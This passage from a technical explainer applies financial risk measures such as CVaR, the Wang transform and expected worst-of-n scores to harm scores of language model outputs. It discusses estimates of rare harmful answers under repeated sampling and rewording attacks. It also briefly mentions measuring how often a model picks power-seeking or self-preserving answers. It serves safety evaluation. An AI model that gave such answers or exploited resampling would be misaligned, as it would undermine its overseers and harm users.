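Any spectrum can be built by stacking steps like this, because it never decreases. A step of height $h$ that begins at level $p$ has an area of $h(1-p)$, which is the share of the mixture that goes to CVaR at level $p$. Pichler gives the general formula, in which $d\varphi(p)$ is the amount by which the spectrum rises at level $p$:

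$$R_\varphi(X) = \varphi(0)\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \int_0^1 (1-p)\,\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X)\,d\varphi(p).$$

The spectrum $2q$ barely separates B from C because it gives little weight to the CVaRs that differ between them. The two models have the same CVaR at every level up to 98%, so a spectral measure can tell them apart only through the CVaRs above that level. Those CVaRs get 0.04% of the mixture with $\varphi(q) = 2q$, 5.1% with the Wang transform at $\lambda = 1$, and 7.1% with the square-root distortion, which gives half of the mixture to the mean. Although $2q$ puts more weight on worse outputs, the resulting measure is close to twice the mean for models that rarely fail.

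A theorem of the mathematician Shigeo Kusuoka (2001) extends this to all law-invariant coherent measures:

$$R(X) = \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \int_0^1 \operatorname{CVaR}_p(X)\,\mu(dp).$$

Each $\mu$ is a mixture of levels, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of such mixtures. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) describes the result as a worst-case mixture of CVaRs and notes that for a spectral measure the set contains only one mixture. Pichler states the theorem for bounded scores and requires outcomes that can be divided as finely as one likes.

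Suppose two evaluators cannot agree on a spectrum. One wants CVaR at 90% and the other wants the average of the mean and CVaR at 99%, so they agree to report whichever number is larger. For model A the two numbers are 10 and 5.5, so they report 10. For model B they are 10 and 50.5, so they report 50.5. This maximum is coherent and law invariant, but no single spectrum can reproduce it.

To see why, suppose one call in a task behaves like model A and another like model B, and B's ten failures all occur in the hundred tasks where A fails. The total harm is 110 in ten tasks and 10 in ninety. Its CVaR at 90% is 20, and the average of its mean and its CVaR at 99% is 56, so the evaluators report the larger, 56. That is less than the sum of the two separate risks, $10 + 50.5 = 60.5$, even though the two harms never offset each other. With a single spectrum, the risk of the total would have to equal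 that sum, because spectral measures are comonotonic additive.

### The Wang transform

The distortion function that carries Wang's name is

$$g(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \lambda\big).$$

The Wang transform converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, moves the position by $\lambda$, and converts it back. Model B exceeds any threshold below 100 with a probability of 1%, which is the chance that a normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With $\lambda = 1$, the cutoff moves to 1.33 standard deviations and the probability becomes 9.2%, so Model B's risk is $100 \times 0.092 = 9.2$.

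*A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 2002) shows that if scores follow a normal distribution, the transform raises their mean by $\lambda$ standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. With $\lambda = 2$, the risk of such scores is therefore their mean plus two standard deviations, the rule that gave an erratic model a risk of 150 on a 100-point scale. For other distributions, the two rules give different results. The transform raises the erratic model's chance of scoring 100 from 50% to 97.7%, so its risk is 97.7, below that of a model that always scores 100.

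Wang took $\lambda$ from finance, where it is the market price of risk, the extra return that investors demand per standard deviation, and he estimated it from prices. Harmful outputs have no market, so an evaluator has to choose $\lambda$ herself. The choice matters a great deal because the spectrum $e^{\lambda z - \lambda^2/2}$ grows without limit as $z$ increases when $\lambda$ is positive. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight is 0.6 at the median, 6.2 at the 99% quantile and 13.3 at the 99.9% quantile.

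### Training a language model under seven weightings

Developers can also use these weights in training. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did so with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to follow instructions. They then trained two scoring models on BeaverTails, a dataset of paired answers labeled for which is more helpful and which is more harmful. One model gives each answer a reward for helpfulness, and the other gives it a cost for harm.

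The baseline was Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −10. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so the baseline had to lower it by about 10.

RAD replaces this limit with a requirement on the quantiles. If $Q_0$ is the quantile function of the starting model's costs and $Q$ that of the trained model's, the requirement is

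$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_0(q) - Q(q),\,0\big)\,dq \ge 10.$$

The weight function $w$ serves as the spectrum. During training, the program samples answers, scores them and computes the quantiles of their costs. Each answer then receives a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed, and the bonus is larger for quantiles where $w$ is larger.

The requirement counts only the quantiles that improve, so a model that has become worse can meet it. Suppose a developer uses the weights of CVaR at 95% to compare model A with its successor, model B. Quantiles between 95% and 99% fall from 10 to 0, an improvement of $20 \times 0.04 \times 10 = 8$. The worst 1% of scores rise from 10 to 100, a deterioration of $20 \times 0.01 \times 90 = 18$ that the requirement leaves out. If the developer required an improvement of 8, model B would pass, although CVaR rose from 10 to 20.

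Chittepu and colleagues guarantee that the trained model's risk is lower than the starting model's by at least the required amount if no quantile gets worse. If some do, their weighted deterioration is subtracted from that amount. They write that this deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges. The requirement itself does little to bring that about, because an answer that lowers a worsened quantile gets almost no credit until the quantile falls below its starting value. In their tests, all seven trained models had a lower risk than the starting model on the measure they were trained for.

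The comparison with Safe RLHF is less uniform. The table gives the share of answers that the cost model judged safe, and the improvement over Safe RLHF in the mean cost and in the measure used for training. Improvements are in arbitrary units that differ between weightings, and a positive value means less harm than the baseline. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

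| Weighting | Safe answers | Improvement in the mean | Improvement in its own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (baseline) | 0.93 ± 0.00 | | |
| Uniform (the mean) | 0.92 ± 0.05 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 |
| VaR at 90%, smoothed | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 |
| CVaR at 90% | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 |
| Linear, $2q$ | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 |
| Power, $3q^2$ | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 |
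| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 |
| Wang, as printed | 0.96 ± 0.00 | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 |

The CVaR weighting gave the clearest result. It cut the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 3% and lowered the cost in the tail, but its mean cost was higher than the baseline's. Its weights are 10 for the worst tenth of answers and 0 for the rest, so the requirement did not push training to lower the cost of the other nine tenths. The higher mean may not matter much, because most of those answers were already safe and a lower cost would only have made them more clearly safe. The reward model also scored the model's answers as less helpful than the baseline's.

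The uniform weighting (0.92) and VaR (0.88) produced a smaller share of safe answers than the baseline, which contradicts the paper's statement that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses. VaR and the linear spectrum also failed to beat the baseline on their own measures. VaR's failure is unsurprising because its weights fall again beyond the 90% quantile, so it penalizes the worst answers less.

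Three runs are too few to settle most of these comparisons, because the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. Only the CVaR weighting improved its own measure by more than that, and only it changed the mean as clearly. Safe RLHF also used a different training algorithm, so the uniform weighting, which targets the mean too, is a fairer comparison for the effect of the weights. But the uniform weighting's share of safe answers varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion.

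The cost model that scored these answers had also guided the training, which favors any method that optimizes against it. Chittepu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o-mini pick the less harmful of two answers. The CVaR-weighted model won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. Its win rate varied by 7.8 points between runs, so this is close to no difference. The power weighting (30.4% wins, 20.7% losses) and the exponential weighting (28.0% wins, 19.9% losses) did better. Both put about three times the average weight on the worst answer, compared with ten times for CVaR.

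The weighting that the paper attributes to Wang is a different one. The paper prints

$$w(q) = \frac{\Phi(z+\lambda)}{1-\Phi(\lambda)},$$

but differentiating the Wang transform gives $e^{\lambda z - \lambda^2/2}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the transform leaves every probability unchanged, so the weight should be 1 everywhere, and the printed formula gives $2q$. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the value in the experiments, the printed weights have a total area of 2.85 instead of 1. Dividing by 2.85 makes them a valid spectrum, but a mild one. No output gets more than 1.45 times the average weight, and the worst 5% get about 7% of the total, compared with 17% under the true transform.

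The experiments probably used the printed formula. The reported improvement in the Wang measure over the starting model is 2.99 times the improvement in the mean, close to the excess area of 2.85. For the CVaR, linear, power and exponential weightings, the same ratio is between 0.98 and 1.10. Rescaling would then reduce the +27.9 in the table to about 9.8. If training used the same weights, the required improvement of 10 was actually about 3.5 after rescaling, and the 0.96 in the Wang row belongs to a spectrum that puts less weight on the worst answers than $2q$ does.

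## Worst-case scores and how hard one looks

A spectral measure spreads its weight over many outputs. The worst-case score gives all the weight to the most harmful one. It is the smallest number that the scores never exceed:

$$R_{\max}(X) = \inf\{t : F(t) = 1\}.$$

The worst-case score is 10 for model A, 100 for model B and 50 for model C. It is coherent because it meets four conditions. Lowering every score cannot raise the largest one, and adding a constant to all scores or changing their units changes the largest in the same way. It is subadditive because the total score of two calls cannot exceed the largest score of one plus the largest score of the other.

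Conditional value at risk (CVaR) approaches the worst-case score as its level approaches 100%, because it averages over a shrinking share of the worst outputs. Model A's CVaR reaches 10 at the 90% level, model C's reaches 50 at 98%, and model B's reaches 100 at 99%. Cherny and Madan, in *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks*, describe the worst case as the most severe risk measure, since no coherent measure can exceed it. The mean is the most lenient law-invariant coherent measure, since no other can fall below it. People who accept coherence and law invariance can therefore put model B's risk anywhere from 1 to 100, but model A's only from 1 to 10.

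The worst-case score does not depend on how often the worst output occurs. A model that scores 100 once in a million outputs has the same worst-case score as one that scores 100 every time.

### Possible, observed and found

The largest possible score is almost useless for comparing language models, because on a 100-point scale it is 100 for every model. A model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so almost any text has some chance of appearing, including the most harmful text a judge could read.

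That chance can be extremely small. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, one of the five models they tested, would answer one of their requests harmfully five times in a trillion. The first harmful answer would take more than 500 years on average at a million tries a day. By the largest possible score, Phi-4 is as dangerous on this request as a model that answers it harmfully every time.

A developer could also lower the largest possible score by changing the sampling settings, without retraining the model. In its tests of toxic text, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) let models choose only among the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability at each step. A cutoff like this makes some texts impossible to generate.

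The largest possible score becomes informative once the evaluator limits either how rare an output can be or how many tries to make. If the evaluator ignores the worst one in a million outputs, the largest remaining score is the value at risk at the 99.9999% level. If the evaluator limits the number of tries, the question becomes how bad the worst output among them is likely to be.

The largest score in a sample reflects such a limit, but it depends on the sample size. Ten random outputs from model B include no harmful ones about 90% of the time, in which case the largest score is 0. This happens 37% of the time with 100 outputs and almost never with 1,000.

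Papers sometimes confuse the worst score found in a sample with the worst score a model could produce. Expected maximum toxicity, a common statistic, is the average of the worst score in a fixed number of samples, as Gehman and colleagues defined it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the "highest possible toxicity score" a model could produce. The paper reports a value of 0.35 for the language model Gemma 7B on non-toxic prompts, but Gemma can certainly produce text more toxic than that.

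The largest score found by deliberate search also depends on the searcher's skill and budget. Even a mild search can raise it greatly. Among the 25 rewordings of the Phi-4 request that Angell and colleagues tested, the worst had an estimated probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times the original's. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that search can find a failure too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss a common one by looking at the wrong kind of prompt or stopping too early.

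### The expected worst of n outputs

An evaluator can fix the effort by choosing a number of outputs, $n$, and computing the expected score of the worst one. Give each output a rank $q$ between 0 and 1, from least to most harmful, so that a random output is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of $n$ independent ranks is at most $q$ only if all of them are, which has probability $q^n$. The density of the highest rank is the derivative, $nq^{n-1}$, so

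$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1,\dots,X_n)] = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(q)\,n q^{n-1}\,dq.$$

This is a spectral measure with spectrum $nq^{n-1}$. The weights never decrease as outputs get worse, so the measure is coherent. Its distortion function is $g(u) = 1-(1-u)^n$, the chance that at least one of $n$ outputs falls among the worst share $u$. Cherny and Madan named this measure MINVAR, and Eberlein and Madan (2009) use it under that name in *Hedge Fund Performance*. The name refers to a minimum because the worst financial outcome is the lowest return.

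| $n$ | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

The measure equals the mean at $n=1$ and approaches the worst-case score as $n$ grows. Model B gets 63.4 at $n=100$ because its harmful outputs all score 100, and a sample of 100 outputs includes at least one of them 63.4% of the time.

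The number $n$ is easier to explain than a level such as 95%. Someone who gets 100 independent answers from model C should expect the worst one to score about 43. The expected worst score at $n=100$ is closely related to CVaR at 99%, since both cap an output's weight at 100 times its original weight. CVaR gives this maximum weight to the entire worst 1%, so it is never lower than the expected worst score. If scores are never negative, the expected worst of $n$ outputs is always at least 63% of CVaR at level $1-1/n$. Model B is close to this limit at $n=100$, with an expected worst score of 63.4 and a CVaR of 100.

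Cherny and Madan prefer the expected worst of $n$ to CVaR partly because it depends on the whole distribution, but its dependence on the less harmful outputs fades quickly as $n$ grows. If the scores of model A's 900 harmless outputs all rose from 0 to 5, its expected worst would rise by about 4 points at $n=2$ but by only 0.0001 at $n=100$.

Another of their reasons is that the measure is easy to estimate. The evaluator draws $n$ scores at random from the data, keeps the worst, repeats this many times and averages the results. This avoids sorting the scores, which matters little for a few thousand outputs.

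Cherny and Madan (2009), in *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, rate an investment by how much stress it can withstand. Under MINVAR, this is the largest $n$ for which the expected minimum of $n$ returns is still positive. A developer could similarly limit the expected worst harm score and find how many outputs a model can produce within that limit. With a limit of 20, model B can produce up to 22 outputs, model C up to 25, and model A any number.

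Eberlein and Madan find it more attractive economically for the weight on the largest losses to grow without limit, but MINVAR caps that weight. The cap matters less on a 100-point scale than in finance, because the scores are also bounded.

### Worst-of-n scores for language models

Gehman and colleagues estimated the expected worst of $n$ for five early language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They had each model write 10,000 short texts without a prompt and scored the texts from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They then estimated the expected maximum score from random groups of $n$ texts. It exceeded 0.5 within 100 texts for all five models, and 0.9 within 1,000 for most of them.

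The researchers also gave the models prompts taken from web text and sampled 25 continuations of each. For non-toxic prompts, depending on the model, the worst score averaged 0.49 to 0.58, and the chance of at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more was 44% to 60%.

These statistics are comparable only when $n$ is the same. *Aya Model* (2024), which uses both to test a multilingual model, notes that they rise as the number of samples grows. Gehman and colleagues' comparison of ways to reduce toxicity may have this problem, since it used only ten continuations per prompt for a slow method called PPLM and 25 for the others. PPLM had the lowest average worst score on non-toxic prompts, 0.32 against 0.37 for the runner-up, but some of that lead may come from its smaller number of samples.

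Averaging each prompt's worst score also gives a different result from pooling all the outputs. Suppose model B's harm comes from one prompt in a hundred that always gets a score of 100. The average worst score is then 1, however many times the evaluator samples each prompt. If every prompt instead has a 1% chance of getting a score of 100 on each sample, the average worst score over ten samples is 9.6. The pooled distribution is the same in both cases, so this statistic is not law invariant. It gives higher scores to models whose failures are spread across prompts, because the evaluator finds more of them by sampling repeatedly.

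### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues used the same kind of statistic with a much larger $n$ in their test of 313 harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful if their judge scored it at least 0.75. The table gives, for each of the five models, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | One most probable answer | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
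| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues report that these counts can change which model looks safer. With one sample per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples it gave them to more. This is the only change of order they mention, and the other three models keep their places in the table. One answer per request is therefore a poor guide to how much risk there is, but it ranks these five models reasonably well.

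As a model gets more tries at each request, the share of requests that have drawn a harmful answer grows at a rate that depends on the requests it almost never answers harmfully. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own probability of a harmful answer per try and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, after many tries, the share of requests that have not yet drawn a harmful answer shrinks roughly in proportion to a negative power of the number of tries, and more slowly when more of the probabilities lie close to zero.

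Judge errors can inflate a count like this, because one wrong verdict among a request's 10,000 answers is enough to add that request to the count. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to answer 63% of requests harmfully at least once. The judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's answers to 82% of the requests, which suggests that errors were rarer than this. Unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, false alarms can explain only a small part of that model's 74%.

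Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They sample from a variant of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ and $\tilde p(y \mid x)$ the variant's, the estimate from $k$ answers is

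$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{\tilde p(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the variant does so half the time. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones, while 1,000 from the variant contain about 500. If the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the variant to give each of these harmful answers, each gets a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimated rate of harm is $500/5{,}000/1{,}000$, or one in 10,000. The method works badly if the variant rarely gives the harmful answers that the original model tends to give, because a few answers with very large weights then dominate the estimate.

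The researchers compared their estimates with brute-force sampling and found that their method reached the same accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But they left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison does not test the very small probabilities for which the method would be most useful. The figure of five in a trillion for Phi-4 was not checked against brute-force sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

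Pernice and Aranguri later reported a method that needs up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and outperforms importance sampling. They tested it on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that drew no harmful answer in 100 tries. The method had to identify which of these requests would draw at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries. Sorting requests this way is easier than accurately estimating each one's probability of drawing a harmful answer.

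### Forecasting the riskiest request

Once an evaluator has estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test request, she can ask how bad the worst request will be after release. Let $G(\tau)$ be the share of requests whose probability is at most $\tau$. If users send $n$ independent requests from the same population, the chance that at least one has a probability above $\tau$ is

$$1 - G(\tau)^n.$$

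If one request in 1,000 has a probability above 10%, a batch of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of containing one. Angell and colleagues tested this forecast on the 7,725 rewordings of their requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest, and found it reliable. The test was fairly easy, though, because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the rest had close paraphrases among the 30%.

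The formula needs an estimate of $G$ at its extreme end. A test of 1,000 requests contains no direct evidence about a request that occurs once in 100,000, so the evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues base their assumption on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and they use the one called the Gumbel distribution.

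Their method first converts each request's probability $r$ into a score $s = -\log(-\log r)$, which rises with $r$. If the tail has the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above $s$ is close to a straight line, $as+b$, at the high end. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share equal to $1/n$ gives the score that one request in $n$ exceeds:

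$$s_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints this with the wrong sign in front of $b$.) The slope $a$ is negative, so each tenfold increase in $n$ raises the score by the same amount, which multiplies $-\log r$ by a constant. Suppose that one request in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then $-\log r$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ give a forecast of about 2% for the worst request in 100,000.

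Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, and used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

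| Forecast for the riskiest request | Gumbel method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The second row matters for safety, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But if the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. These misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average error in plain probability was below 0.02.

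In these experiments, the researchers measured harm as the probability of one fixed sentence, which they could compute without sampling. That sentence stands in for many possible harmful answers, so its probability can be far lower than the chance of a harmful answer. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling repeatedly and using a looser definition of harm that counted any answer containing a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts there were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

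The method also worked on requests that were not meant to elicit harm. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions for an application, and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The method's average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

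These forecasts all assume that the test requests come from the same population as the later ones. Attackers who learn from earlier failures and users who find new uses for a model both break this assumption. The largest gap between test and deployment was three orders of magnitude, from hundreds of requests to hundreds of thousands, and extending the line to billions would still rely on the same ten points. Pernice and Aranguri add that the pattern may reflect how the harmfulness of prompts varies within a collection more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, writing the test prompts differently could change the forecast for the same model.

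Forecasts like these can also guide a deliberate search. Jones and colleagues considered an evaluator choosing between a cheap model for generating attacks and a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per request. The forecasts identified the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

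### Judging a model by its worst output

Scoring a model by its worst output makes the most sense when a single failure can cause great harm. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, its harmless answers to other people do not make up for it. An attacker can also ask again until something works, so the attacker's result is the worst of many answers and the average hardly matters.

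The worst-case score is the highest quantile, so like any value at risk it depends only on the order of the scores. Unlike the lower quantiles, it is also subadditive. Fadina, Liu and Wang proved that it is the only law-invariant coherent measure that depends only on order. An evaluator could therefore use it even if she trusted her judge only to pick the worse of two outputs.

The main objection is that the worst output does not show how often failures occur. A developer who followed the maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, would see no benefit in cutting the rate of severe failures from one in ten to one in a million. The largest possible score is also about the same for every language model, so the rule would not help the developer choose between models, except perhaps to favor one that cannot reply at all.

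Using the largest score found in testing avoids this problem but rewards poor testing. A developer who samples ten outputs from model B will probably report a worst score of 0, and one who samples 1,000 will almost certainly report 100, so the same model appears more dangerous when it is tested more thoroughly. A single mistake by the judge can also determine the result, whereas an average over 50 outputs would dilute it.

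The expected worst of $n$ removes the penalty for careful testing, because a developer who samples more outputs gets a better estimate of the same number. It also reflects some of what an attacker could achieve if $n$ is set to the number of tries an attacker could make. It does not cover an attacker who changes the prompt after each failure, because the later tries no longer come from the same distribution. Evaluators still need a deliberate search for that threat. The result is most useful when they report what they searched and how many attempts they made, because readers may otherwise mistake a low score from a short search for evidence that the model is safe.

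## How errors in the tail move each measure

A low risk number can come from a safe model or from a test that happened to miss the failures. A measure that gives more weight to the worst outputs depends on fewer outputs, so a new sample or a few judging mistakes can change it more.

### Few outputs in the tail

In the study by Abhishek and colleagues, which uses 901 prompts, conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 95% averages the worst 45 or so answers. They therefore group models into risk tiers where their data cannot distinguish models with similar scores.

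Smaller tests produce much larger errors. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 outputs from model B. In 37% of such tests, no output is harmful, so the mean, value at risk (VaR), CVaR, every spectral measure and the worst-case score are all 0. In another 37%, exactly one output is harmful, and CVaR at 95% averages one score of 100 and four of 0, which gives the correct value, 20. In the remaining 26%, at least two outputs are harmful and CVaR at 95% is 40 or more.

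Model A is much easier to measure. About 98% of samples of 100 outputs contain at least five that score 10, and CVaR at 95% is then 10, the correct value. Model B is twice as risky by this measure, but it looks safer than model A in 37% of tests of this size. Small tests therefore tend to make models with rare, severe failures look safer than they are.

### No failures in 1,000 outputs

A test without a single failure still puts an upper limit on the risk. If a share $q$ of a model's outputs score above 0, the chance that 1,000 independent outputs all score 0 is $(1-q)^{1000}$. This chance is 5% when

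$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

At any higher failure rate, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of outputs are harmful. She has no evidence about how harmful those outputs would be, so she has to assume that they all score 100. The limit on CVaR is then 100 times the share of the tail that they could fill:

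$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p \le 100 \times \min\left(\frac{0.003}{1-p},\ 1\right).$$

This gives 6 at the 95% level, 30 at 99% and 100 at 99.9%. At 99.9%, the tail is 0.1% of outputs. Unseen failures could make up three times that share, enough to fill the whole tail, so the clean test can't rule out any value of the measure at this level.

The same argument works for any distortion measure with a concave distortion function $g$, and the limit is $100\,g(0.003)$. This limit is 0.3 for the mean, 4.0 for the Wang transform with $\lambda = 1$, 5.5 for the square-root distortion and 100 for the worst-case score. For VaR the limit is 0 at both 95% and 99%, because failures in 0.3% of outputs cannot change either quantile.

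To show that CVaR at 99% is at most 10, a developer has to establish that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure. Showing the same bound for CVaR at 99.9% takes about 30,000.

All these figures assume independent outputs. If the 1,000 outputs came from 100 prompts with ten answers each, and a bad prompt always produces a harmful answer, the test amounts to 100 independent trials. The limit on the failure rate then rises to about 3%, and the limit on CVaR at 95% rises from 6 to 59.

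### The standard error of a quantile and of a tail average

When a test does find failures, the evaluator needs a standard error for her estimate. Chen and colleagues give large-sample formulas for both VaR and CVaR. For VaR it is

$$\operatorname{SE}(\operatorname{VaR}_p) \approx \frac{1}{f(\operatorname{VaR}_p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $f$ is the density of the scores, which measures how closely they crowd around the quantile. In a sample of 1,000, the position of the true 95% quantile typically varies by about seven ranks. If scores are dense there, seven ranks make little difference to the score, and if they are sparse, the difference can be large. Harm scores often have no density at all, because many outputs share a score. For model A, moving seven ranks from position 950 leaves the VaR at 10, while model B's VaR at 99% sits right at a jump. Chen and colleagues avoid estimating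 the density by using the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the observed scores and measuring how much the quantile varies among them.

The formula for CVaR is simpler:

$$\operatorname{SE}(\operatorname{CVaR}_p) \approx \frac{1}{1-p}\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\max(X, \operatorname{VaR}_p)\big)}{n}}.$$

By the minimization formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, CVaR is the mean of $t + \max(X-t,0)/(1-p)$ when the threshold $t$ is set to VaR, so its standard error is that of a mean. A small error in $t$ hardly matters because this mean is nearly flat around its minimum at VaR.

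Model B's true CVaR at 95% is 20, and an estimate from 1,000 outputs has a standard error of 6.3. Each harmful output in the sample adds 2 points, so a sample with seven gives 14 and one with thirteen gives 26. The standard error is 4.4 for model C and zero for model A, because model A's whole tail has the same score. Reducing model B's standard error to 2 would take about 10,000 outputs.

At higher levels the estimate is also too low on average. Model B's CVaR at 99% is 100, the top of the scale, so sampling error can lower the estimate but not raise it. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, seven harmful outputs give an estimate of 70, while thirteen still give 100. The average estimate from samples of this size is about 88.

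### Heavy tails and tail averages that do not exist

Suppose a scale has no upper limit, such as money lost, and losses again follow the power law $P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. For a sample of 1,000, the formulas above give these standard errors, as a percentage of the true value.

| Tail index $\alpha$ | VaR at 95% | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8% | 4.6% |
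| 3 | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| 2.2 | 6.3% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 9.2% | no finite standard error |
| 0.9 | 15% | CVaR is infinite |

As the tail gets heavier, VaR becomes gradually harder to estimate, and CVaR becomes harder much faster. If the tail index is 2 or less, the losses have infinite variance. As long as the index is above 1, CVaR still exists and larger samples still bring the estimate closer to it, but slowly, and the standard error calculated from the sample is misleading.

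When the tail index is 1 or less, the tail average has no finite value. Wang and Ziegel note that a distortion measure of such a risk can be infinite. An evaluator can still average the worst 5% of any sample and get a finite number, but with an index of 0.5, collecting ten times as many losses will typically make that number about ten times as large. If the estimate keeps growing with the sample, she should probably report a quantile instead.

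### Judge errors

A judge that wrongly gives a harmless answer a score of 100 puts that answer at the very end of the tail. Suppose a judge does this to 0.5% of model A's 900 harmless outputs, which is 0.45% of all its outputs. The worst 5% then consists of 0.45% that score 100 and 4.55% that score 10, so CVaR at 95% becomes

$$\frac{0.0045 \times 100 + 0.0455 \times 10}{0.05} = 18.1.$$

| Measure | Model A, correct scores | Model A, with judge errors | Largest possible shift |
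|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| VaR at 95% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| VaR at 99% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR at 95% | 10 | 18.1 | 9 |
| CVaR at 99% | 10 | 50.5 | 45 |
| Wang transform, $\lambda = 1$ | 3.9 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Square-root distortion | 3.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Worst-case score | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The last column gives the largest change in the measure, for any model, that wrong scores on 0.45% of outputs could cause. Such errors change the probability of exceeding any threshold by at most 0.45 percentage points. A concave distortion function rises fastest at zero, so changing a probability by $\varepsilon$ changes its distorted value by at most $g(\varepsilon)$. On a 100-point scale, the measure can therefore shift by at most $100\,g(\varepsilon)$. For CVaR this is $100\,\varepsilon/(1-p)$, so CVaR at 99% is five times as sensitive to judge errors as CVaR at 95%.

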